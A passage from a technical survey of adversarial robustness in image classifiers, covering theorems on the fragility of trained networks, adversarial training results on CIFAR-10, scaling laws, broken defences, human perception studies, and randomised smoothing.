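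A large average distance again requires $p$ to be on the order of $nd$, but the constants make the bound weak for CIFAR-10. If $K$ and $c$ are 1, ε is 0.1 and there is one parameter per image, the bound is 0.54 of an image's length, far above the perturbation sizes that researchers allow. The theorem shows how the required size grows with the data, but it does not establish that present networks are too small. In experiments by von Berg and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances to the boundary. They were also more accurate on test images, so the experiments do not separate the effect of size on robustness from its effect on accuracy.

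## Vulnerability traced to neural networks and their training

Training may produce a fragile classifier even when a robust one exists and the data is sufficient to learn it. Several groups have proved that ordinary training of small neural networks does this on some kinds of data.

### Maximum margin in parameter space

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with two layers,

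$$N(x)=\sum_{j} v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z),$$

where the sign of $N(x)$ is the predicted label. Each term of the sum is a neuron. It is active if $w_j\cdot x+b_j$ is positive and contributes nothing otherwise.

In their simplest example, there are $d$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions. Input $x_i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Half of the inputs are positive and half negative. Two networks with one neuron per input both output exactly 1 on every positive input and −1 on every negative one:

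- Network A has weights $w_j = 2x_j/d$ and constants $b_j=-1$. Each input activates only its own neuron. An attacker has to move the input by $\sqrt d/2$ to activate another neuron or switch off the input's own.
- Network B has weights $w_j = x_j/d$ and constants $b_j=0$. Each input leaves every other neuron exactly at its threshold, so a tiny change can activate thousands of them.

With 10,000 dimensions, every input has length 100, and network A withstands any l2 change shorter than 50. To fool network B on a positive input, an attacker can add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative inputs, a change of length 2.83. Each of the 5,000 negative neurons then subtracts 0.0004 from the output, which falls from 1 to −1.

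Training favours networks like B because of how the loss behaves once the network classifies every training input correctly. The usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yN(x)})$, keeps falling as the outputs grow. Doubling all the parameters multiplies every output by four without altering any label, so the parameters grow forever and only their direction settles. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had proved that this direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

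$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{for every training input,}$$

where θ lists all the parameters. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. Solving the problem gives the largest margin, meaning the largest score on the worst training input, for a given length of θ.

For a linear model with no constant term, the length of θ is also the slope of the score. Maximising the margin therefore gives the same boundary as a support vector machine, the one farthest from the training inputs. In a network, the length of the parameter vector and the slope of the output can differ greatly. The squared length of the parameter vector is 20,004 for network A and 10,001 for network B, so network B has the larger margin relative to the length of its parameter vector, although it is far easier to fool.

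The example only compares two networks. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers every stationary point, so it holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights. It assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps that eventually classifies every training input correctly. The $m$ training inputs must have length $\sqrt d$, each class must make up at least a fixed share of them, and

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

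where $p$ is the largest absolute dot product between two of them. The inputs therefore have to be nearly perpendicular. A single perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ then changes the label of every training input. The attacker subtracts it from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones.

The perturbation points along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so it combines small steps in the direction of every training input. If the inputs are perpendicular, the combined length of $m$ steps grows with $\sqrt m$, while their effect on the score grows with $m$. The linear argument about pixels has the same structure. The direction depends only on the training set, so the same perturbation fools every two-layer network trained to convergence on that set. This is another possible explanation of transfer.

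In experiments with randomly labelled inputs in up to 1,000 dimensions, a single perturbation far shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the network's labels for at least 92 percent of the training inputs, even when the training set was much larger than the theorem allows. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. Vardi and colleagues trained the networks until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, much further than is normal.

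### Clusters, and a comparison with nearest neighbours

The theorem covers only attacks on training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new inputs and larger training sets. The data forms $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$. Inputs in a cluster share a label and are normally distributed around its centre, with a standard deviation of at most 1 in every coordinate. With at least $k(\ln d)^2$ training examples, a two-layer network trained to convergence labels almost all new inputs correctly. But if each label has a constant fraction of the clusters, a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ fools the network on almost all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand changes of $\sqrt d/8$.

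The conditions are strict. They allow at most nine clusters when there are 3,072 coordinates, the centres are exactly perpendicular and σ is $1/\sqrt d$. If σ is 1, even two clusters require about 1.4 million coordinates.

Frei and colleagues also compared the network with a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. When σ is $1/\sqrt d$, inputs from the same cluster are a roughly constant distance apart, while those from different clusters are about $\sqrt d$ apart. Both classifiers are accurate on new inputs, but the nearest-neighbour classifier is more robust than the network, since fooling it takes a change of order $\sqrt d$.

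However, a linear classifier can have the same weakness. One whose weights are the sum of the positive cluster centres minus the sum of the negative ones is also accurate, and an attacker can fool it with a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. The trained network is nonlinear, but like this linear classifier it responds to changes along all $k$ cluster directions at once.

### A different activation function

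On almost the same data, replacing the ReLU may be enough to make ordinary training find a robust network. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, scale the $K$ cluster centres to length 1 and make them exactly perpendicular. They compare two classifiers. Let $x_k$ be the component of the input along centre $k$, and let the first $K_1$ clusters be positive:

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\le K_1}x_k\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k>K_1}x_k\Big),$$

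$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{k\le K_1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_k)^p-\sum_{k>K_1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_k)^p.$$

$F$ uses only the average direction of each class, while $F^{(p)}$ uses every cluster separately.

Suppose there are 100 clusters, half of them positive, and the input is the centre of a positive one. $F$ gives it a score of 1. The attacker lowers all 50 positive components by 0.01 and raises all 50 negative ones by 0.01, a change of length 0.1. The positive components now sum to 0.5, as do the negative ones, so the score is 0 and any further step in the same direction changes the label. With $p=3$, the same change leaves the score of $F^{(p)}$ at about 0.97, because cubing makes the many small components negligible.

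An attacker needs a change of about $1/\sqrt K$ to fool $F$ and about $\sqrt2/2$, or 0.71, to fool $F^{(p)}$ if $p$ is at least 2. The second figure is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could be more robust at the centres. Both results assume that the clusters are tight enough for the number of dimensions.

To make training find $F^{(p)}$, Min and Vidal replace each neuron's output with

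$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $x$. When training starts from very small weights, neurons change direction first and then grow. With the ordinary ReLU, every training input that activates a neuron has equal influence on its direction, so the neuron turns towards the class average. With $p=3$, inputs at a smaller angle to the neuron have more influence, and the neuron tends to turn towards a single cluster.

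The robustness of the two formulas is a theorem, but the claim that training reaches them is a conjecture. Min and Vidal proved part of the conjecture, about the turning phase, for a training set that consists of the exact cluster centres. Networks they trained on 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions came close to $F$ with the ordinary ReLU and to $F^{(3)}$ with the new function.

Two-layer networks trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones were also harder to fool with l-infinity changes when $p$ was larger. They were slightly more accurate on unaltered digits too, although their neurons did not learn individual digits. The same held for photographs of objects in ten arbitrary groups, with features from a pretrained deep network as inputs. These gains required no adversarial training, so at least some of the fragility of the ordinary networks came from their design.

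### Directions that training leaves alone

A trained network can also be fragile in directions in which the data does not vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) assumes that the data lies in a subspace with $\ell$ fewer dimensions than the full $d$-dimensional space. Each gradient step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs, which has no component orthogonal to the subspace. The orthogonal component of the weights therefore keeps its random starting value, and it affects the network's output when an attacker moves an input off the subspace.

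For an input $x$ in the subspace, their theorem gives a perturbation perpendicular to the subspace that changes the label and has a length of at most

$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of neurons and $k$ is the number of active neurons that push towards the other label. If half of the dimensions are unused and $k = m/4$, the bound is 64 times the score. An input with 150,528 coordinates of typical size 1 has length 388, so for a score of 1 the bound is about a sixth of the input's length. The direction is the same for every input with the same predicted label.

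The theorem makes no other assumption about the arrangement or number of training inputs, but it assumes that training adjusts only the first layer. It also requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which in this example allows only about 110 neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this limit to their method of proof.

A nearest-neighbour classifier does not have this weakness. If all stored examples lie in the subspace, a perpendicular change of length $t$ adds $t^2$ to the squared distance from each of them, so the nearest example stays the same. A linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero also avoids it, because gradient training never gives it weight outside the subspace. The weakness comes from random starting weights combined with directions missing from the data.

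Smaller starting weights reduce the problem. Networks usually start with weights of variance $1/d$. Reducing this to about $1/d^2$ makes the slope outside the subspace so small that, for a score of about 1, the change needed to fool the network is comparable to the length of the input. Penalizing the squared weights also works, because it shrinks the untrained weights a little at every step. In an experiment with three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted changes but had almost no effect on attacks that stayed within the subspace.

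Photographs only approximately meet the premise that the data vary in only some directions. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95 percent of the variation, but the remaining 5 percent still provides some information about the other directions during training.

### Feature compression

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with the best possible classifier for a task. The simplest example has $d$ training inputs, each with its own label and $d$ coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The network has one output per label and chooses the label with the highest output. On training input $x_i$, output $i$ is exactly 1 and all the others are 0.

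The benchmark is the classifier that picks the label of the nearest training input. The training inputs are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so this classifier withstands changes of nearly half that distance, or about 71 when there are $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions. The network fails after a change whose typical size does not grow with $d$.

The proof treats the network as linear. Because output $i$ is 0 on the other 9,999 training inputs, it is also 0 on every linear combination of them. Those combinations fill all but one dimension of the space, so output $i$ can depend only on the remaining direction. Input $x_i$ has length 100, but its component in that direction is a single standard normal number, typically about 1. Removing this component lowers output $i$ to 0, and a similarly small adjustment raises another output to 1. The whole change has a root-mean-square length of 2 in any number of dimensions,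 by the formula in the proof.

Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network uses only a small part of the information in the input, while the nearest-input rule uses all of it. The ratio between the two tolerances grows with $\sqrt d$. They extend the argument to deeper and nonlinear networks, under assumptions about the weights, and report that experiments with trained networks, including some for ImageNet, match the theory.

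The example does not show that networks have to be fragile. The nearest training input is the one with the highest value of

$$x_j\cdot x-\tfrac12\|x_j\|^2,$$

which is a linear function of $x$. A linear network with constants can therefore implement the best classifier exactly. The fragility comes from requiring each output to be exactly 0 on every other training input. Gao and colleagues defend this requirement on the grounds that it fits networks trained in practice, but it makes feature compression a consequence of how a network fits its training data, and a different fit with the same architecture would avoid it.

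### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute more of the vulnerability to the data. They argue that images contain patterns that really do predict the label but that small changes can reverse. Training a classifier only for accuracy rewards it for using these patterns.

To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image, within an l2 budget of 0.5, so that an ordinarily trained network gave it a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained on the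 original set and 10 percent for guessing.

A harder version of the experiment relabelled every class as the next one in a fixed order, so all dogs, for instance, received the same wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like to a person would get every dog wrong. The new network still classified 43.7 percent of the test photographs correctly, so it must have learned patterns from the small alterations that also hold for ordinary photographs.

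If such features are in the data, decision trees and support vector machines could learn them too, which would help explain why some attacks transfer between model families. But this experiment used neural networks both to alter the images and to learn from them, so it does not show that a random forest or a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same relabelled images would do better than chance.

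Gao and colleagues dispute the division of features into robust and fragile. In their example, the one direction the network uses is part of a perfectly robust feature, the whole input, so removing that direction from the data would discard useful information. They also cite later work in which networks trained on robust features still failed under stronger attacks.

The data and the training method can both contribute to a classifier's vulnerability. In the clustered data studied by Frei and colleagues, the average direction of a class is a predictive but fragile feature. A trained two-layer network relies on it, but a nearest-neighbour classifier does not. A fragile feature harms only the classifiers that use it, and the model family and training method affect whether a classifier does.

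### From two layers to deep networks

The maximum-margin theorem also covers some deep networks, but the proofs of fragility depend on the network having two layers. The theorem requires that scaling all the parameters by the same factor multiplies every output by a fixed power of that factor. Deep networks with bias terms in their later layers usually don't meet this condition.

The data is a larger obstacle because photographs are far from perpendicular, since pixel values are never negative. Two unrelated photographs whose pixels average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, compared with 0 for perpendicular inputs. Subtracting the average image helps, as Min and Vidal did for MNIST, but images with the same class or background can still resemble each other.

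Even if photographs met the premises of the theorem by Vardi and colleagues, the perturbations it guarantees would be much larger than those that fool real networks. For exactly perpendicular inputs with 3,072 coordinates, the theorem allows at most 1,024 training examples. The guaranteed perturbation is then 1/32 of an input's length, or about 3 percent, ignoring constants. In tests by Fawzi's group, changes less than a hundredth as long often fooled ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which the theorem allows but does not explain.

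Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, covers deep networks, but only before training. He treats an input as a row of positions with $d$ numbers at each, and assumes that the weights of the first, convolutional layer come from a distribution that rotations leave unchanged. The later layers can have any width and depth if every activation function is odd, meaning that $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, and $d$ is even. For any fixed input on which the output is not exactly 0, some change of at most

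$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}$$

times the input's length alters the predicted label, with a probability of at least $1-2e^{-\tau^2/32}$ over the random weights. With a single position and 10,000 numbers, a change of 11 percent is enough with 95 percent probability. A second theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth with random normal weights in every layer, provided that $d$ and the number of channels in each layer grow faster than the logarithm of the input size.

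The proof applies concentration of measure to rotations of an input instead of to the data. Rotating the numbers at every position has the same effect on the distribution of outputs as drawing new weights for the first layer. With odd activation functions, each label covers half of the rotated copies of an input, so almost every copy is close to a copy with the other label. The proof does not show how to find a small change that flips the label, but earlier work had shown that a single gradient step finds one in many random fully connected networks.

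The guarantee is vacuous if each pixel counts as a position, because an ordinary colour photograph has only three numbers per pixel. An untrained network's label is also arbitrary, so changing it is not a mistake. Training may remove this sensitivity, although Melamed and colleagues show one way part of it can survive.

These theorems are strong evidence that ordinary gradient training can fail to find a robust network when one exists, but weaker evidence about how much of the fragility of deep image classifiers this failure explains. None of them covers adversarial training, which changes the loss so that a network like B no longer fits the training data well.

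## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10: the practical record and a comparison with people

Adversarial training replaces each training input with an altered one chosen to raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over worst cases:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the change δ, and the defender solves the outer one by choosing the parameters θ.

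For a linear model, the inner problem has the exact solution given earlier, which moves the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ towards the wrong label. With labels of 1 and −1, adversarial training of a logistic regression therefore minimises the average of

$$\log\left(1+e^{-y f(x)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\right).$$

In the earlier example with one strong coordinate and 900 weak ones that the attacker can cancel, the weights on all 900 are zero at the minimum, and the resulting classifier has the lowest possible error under attack.

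A network's inner problem has no such solution, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Run the attack on each image. A common setting for a budget of 8/255 is ten steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images and adjust the parameters to lower it.
4. Attack the next batch from scratch, because the new parameters have new weak points.

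If step 2 finds the true worst case, the adjustment in step 3 also lowers the inner maximum. Otherwise, training lowers the loss for a milder case, which is smaller than the true worst-case loss.

The attack greatly increases the compute needed for training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured this compute in forward passes, where one pass means running the network on an image once. An ordinary update takes the equivalent of about three passes. Their adversarial update takes about 27, nine times as many, and the ten attack steps account for 20 of those.

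Training with single-step attacks takes much less computation than training with multi-step attacks, but it can fail abruptly. In this failure, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to withstand one large step but not several small ones, and its robust accuracy falls to almost zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong one-step method failed this way about half the time. With an added safeguard, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 failed, and a small network reached a robust accuracy of 50.45 percent at 8/255.

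### Robust accuracy from 2018 to 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three that follow gradients and one that uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. If a different attack reduces a network's accuracy further, the leaderboard ranks the network by that lower accuracy.

The table gives some of the leading results at 8/255. The numbers after "WideResNet" are the network's depth and width.

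| Year | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
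| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first row is the network from Mądry and colleagues, and the last is the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues. The Bartoldson network still ranked first on the leaderboard on 2 April 2026, when the leaderboard listed no CIFAR-10 network published after 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models. An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard has 94.78 percent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

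Without added images, the best robust accuracy on the list is 58.09 percent. About half of the gain since 2018 therefore depends on extra images, which agrees with the argument of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more data. But the synthetic images complicate that argument, because the generator used for the 2023 network was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Given the generator's built-in assumptions about images, the 50,000 original photographs must therefore contain enough information for a robust accuracy of about 70 percent, even though adversarial training on the photographs alone does not extract it.

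Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so the two have not strictly traded off over this range. Defended networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended networks on this list with ordinary networks. The defended networks' clean accuracy averaged 87.49 percent, about 12 points below the best ordinary classifier and an average of 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Part of the 12-point gap therefore comes from weaker designs rather than from the defence.

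All of these robust accuracies are upper limits. One small network on the list comes with proofs, and its guaranteed accuracy is 32.24 percent.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using generators of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance $q$, which is zero when generated images match real ones statistically. For $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, their main formula is

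$$\text{loss}=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images. In a separate fit, robust accuracy is roughly 1.26 − 0.75 × loss.

Their best network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. With $q$ = 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which gives a predicted accuracy of 74 percent. Most of the loss is in the last term, which neither a larger network nor more images can reduce. Halving the first term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Doing both takes about 370 times as much computation and raises the predicted accuracy by about five points.

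With unlimited network size and data, the formula levels off at about 84 percent if image quality stays the same and about 90 percent if the synthetic images are perfect. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that approaching 90 percent would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

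The formula was more useful for planning at ordinary scales. It implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained longer with the same total computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69 to 71.59 percent.

The 90 percent limit is much less certain. It comes from extrapolating results for one family of convolutional networks over nearly nine orders of magnitude of computation, and a second formula that fits the data about as well levels off at 87 percent. The limit also describes only one training recipe, so a better algorithm could exceed it.

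### Attacked images that people misread

To find out what the 90 percent limit might mean, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. On average, they gave about 64 percent of these images the original label. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46 percent.

The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image stayed valid if at least two of the four judges (the three people and GPT-4) chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. One image of a horse, for instance, had come to look like a dog. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71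 to 79.49 percent and the estimate for people to 96.46 percent.

The figure of 90 percent is not a human robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attack was aimed at a network, and one aimed at people might fool them more often. The judges also did about 25 percent better on the unaltered versions, so they misread more than a tenth of those too. Some of their errors therefore come from 32 × 32 pixel photographs that were hard to recognise even before the attack. The judges were also only three colleagues, which is a very small sample.

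Even so, the images show that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what some CIFAR-10 photographs depict. The benchmark uses the corrupted-instance definition, so a classifier that calls the altered horse a dog is marked wrong. A classifier that labels every image as people do therefore can't reach 100 percent accuracy at this budget.

A classifier that departs from human judgement might still answer "horse". The nearest-class rule described earlier would, although nobody knows how to extend it accurately to new photographs.

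### Defences that failed

Adversarial training became the main empirical defence partly because many alternatives failed. Most of them seemed to work because gradient-based attacks couldn't get useful gradients from them.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before the image reaches the network. A pixel with the value 0.48 becomes 0. Changing it slightly has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack doesn't change it. But a change of 8/255 raises the pixel to 0.511, which rounds to 1. The network can therefore still be vulnerable to changes that the attack fails to find.

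An attacker can get around this by running the defence as it is but computing the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is not exact, but it points in a useful direction. If a defence obscures its gradient by changing the input at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference that were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on hidden gradients.

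Defenders then began to test their own work with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 recent defences whose designers had tried such attacks (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). One of these defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values survive, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the network's behaviour nearby. Tramèr's group instead estimated the overall slope from many nearby points, and reduced the robust accuracy of one such network to 0.16 percent.

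A more recent defence, MeanSparse (2024), modifies a network after adversarial training. It replaces an internal value with that feature's average whenever the two are close. This blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also blocks their gradients. The table shows how MeanSparse fared when RobustBench added results from an attack that replaces this step with a smooth one when computing the gradient.

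| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Both apparent gains turned into losses. *VanillaBench* still gives 75.28 percent as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, two years after MeanSparse appeared.

A broken defence shows that one classifier was less robust than its designers believed, not that every classifier for the same data must fail. The networks underneath MeanSparse, for example, kept their robust accuracy. Adversarially trained networks have also held up well under further testing. When RobustBench checked some of them with an additional attack, their robust accuracy typically fell by about a tenth of a percentage point or less. RobustBench's rules exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero, which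 makes its results more reliable but also rules out decision trees and nearest neighbours. All 98 defended models on its CIFAR-10 list are neural networks.

### Adversarial examples for people

Human vision is often cited as proof that robust recognition is possible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks on networks transfer to people. They built each perturbation to fool ten convolutional networks at once, blurring the networks' inputs to imitate the eye. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

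The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted visual processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which had almost no effect on networks. For pets, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on attacked photographs than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the control.

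In a separate test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered to make networks answer "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the targeted label more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the image harder to see.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect for an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. Attacked images raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95 percent confidence interval), a moderate effect (Cohen's d = 0.66). When participants had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5 percent on attacked images and 8.9 percent on controls. Veerabadran and colleagues caution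 that such large perturbations may simply have covered important details.

Their main experiments used smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the photograph showed an object other than a cat. One version carried a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other carried the mirror image of that perturbation.

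| Comparison | Participants | Choices above chance, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More like the true class, against less like it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Towards a wrong class, against the mirrored perturbation | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Towards one wrong class, against towards another | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

People chose the networks' favoured version about 54 to 56 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation.

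People are sensitive to the same patterns as ordinary networks, but much less so. A participant who finds one photograph of an elephant slightly more cat-like than another still sees an elephant, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets every image wrong under a direct attack at 8/255.

The comparison is also unfair to the networks, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain. All attacks on people so far have been made using substitute models, so they can only give a lower limit on human vulnerability. Better substitutes produce stronger attacks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small perturbations can strongly change which object people see when made with adversarially trained networks, but not when made with ordinary ones. *L-WISE* (2024) instead used such a network to make small changes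 that helped people recognise the correct category.

Whether such images count as adversarial examples for people depends on the definition. If the true label is whatever people see given enough time, a change that makes everyone see a dog makes it an image of a dog, so nobody has made a mistake under the error-region definition. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the images only briefly, since the same people could recognise the original object when they had longer to look.

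Some of the agreement between people and networks may come from how researchers ask the question. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) re-examined reports that people can guess the labels networks give to adversarial images. The agreement was weak and seemed to reflect educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. It fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. The mirrored controls of Veerabadran and colleagues partly address this objection, because the perturbation has the same size and colours in both versions.

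Robust networks also disagree with people on images without small perturbations. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between those two labels. Each network matched their choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on the pictures made with it. But the design forces an average of about 50 percent, because a person who agrees with one network of a pair disagrees with the other.

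Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. These networks withstand small changes to photographs, but their boundaries between classes still differ from people's.

### The gap between networks, people and estimated ceilings

The best CIFAR-10 network is about 17 points below the rough estimate for people, and also below the ceilings of 82 to 93 percent estimated earlier for classifiers with comparable clean accuracy. Neural networks improved from 44 to 74 percent on the same test images, so most of the shortfall in 2018 came from the training methods and data.

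The remaining gap may have the same causes, although the scaling laws suggest that the present recipe can't close it with a practical amount of data and computation. That points to a limit on learning, either because robust classifiers take too much data and computation to learn or because adversarial training is an inefficient way to find them. Synthetic images improved robustness without any new photographs, which supports the second explanation for at least part of the gap.

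Neither the human results nor the leaderboard can show whether the limits on robustness are specific to neural networks. People learn to see from far more varied experience than CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training photographs, so their greater robustness could come from their data as easily as from the design of the brain. The leaderboard compares neural networks only with each other.

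## Randomised smoothing: a certificate for any classifier

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction. *LiST* (2026) points out that true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The robust accuracies on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are measured under attack, so they are upper limits.

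A certificate does not cover changes larger than its radius, and it covers changes in another norm only after a conversion that may greatly shrink that radius. It guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, whether or not the prediction was right. If a change within the radius alters the true label, as when the grey square is darkened from 0.51 to 0.49, a certificate for the correct original label guarantees a mistake.

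The exact certificates for tree ensembles depend on the shape of the leaves, but randomised smoothing works for every model family because it requires no information about the classifier's form.

### From votes to a radius

Smoothing turns an existing classifier $f$, the base classifier, into a new classifier $g$. To label an input, $g$ adds random noise to it many times, runs $f$ on every noisy copy and returns the most common label:

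$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise η is independent and normally distributed in every coordinate, with standard deviation σ.

The first proofs for this method came from differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised output can reveal about its input. They understated the radius, as *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) recounts. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the votes alone can justify. If $f$ returns the winning label with a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, then $g$ gives the same label after every l2 change shorter than

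$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the probability that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
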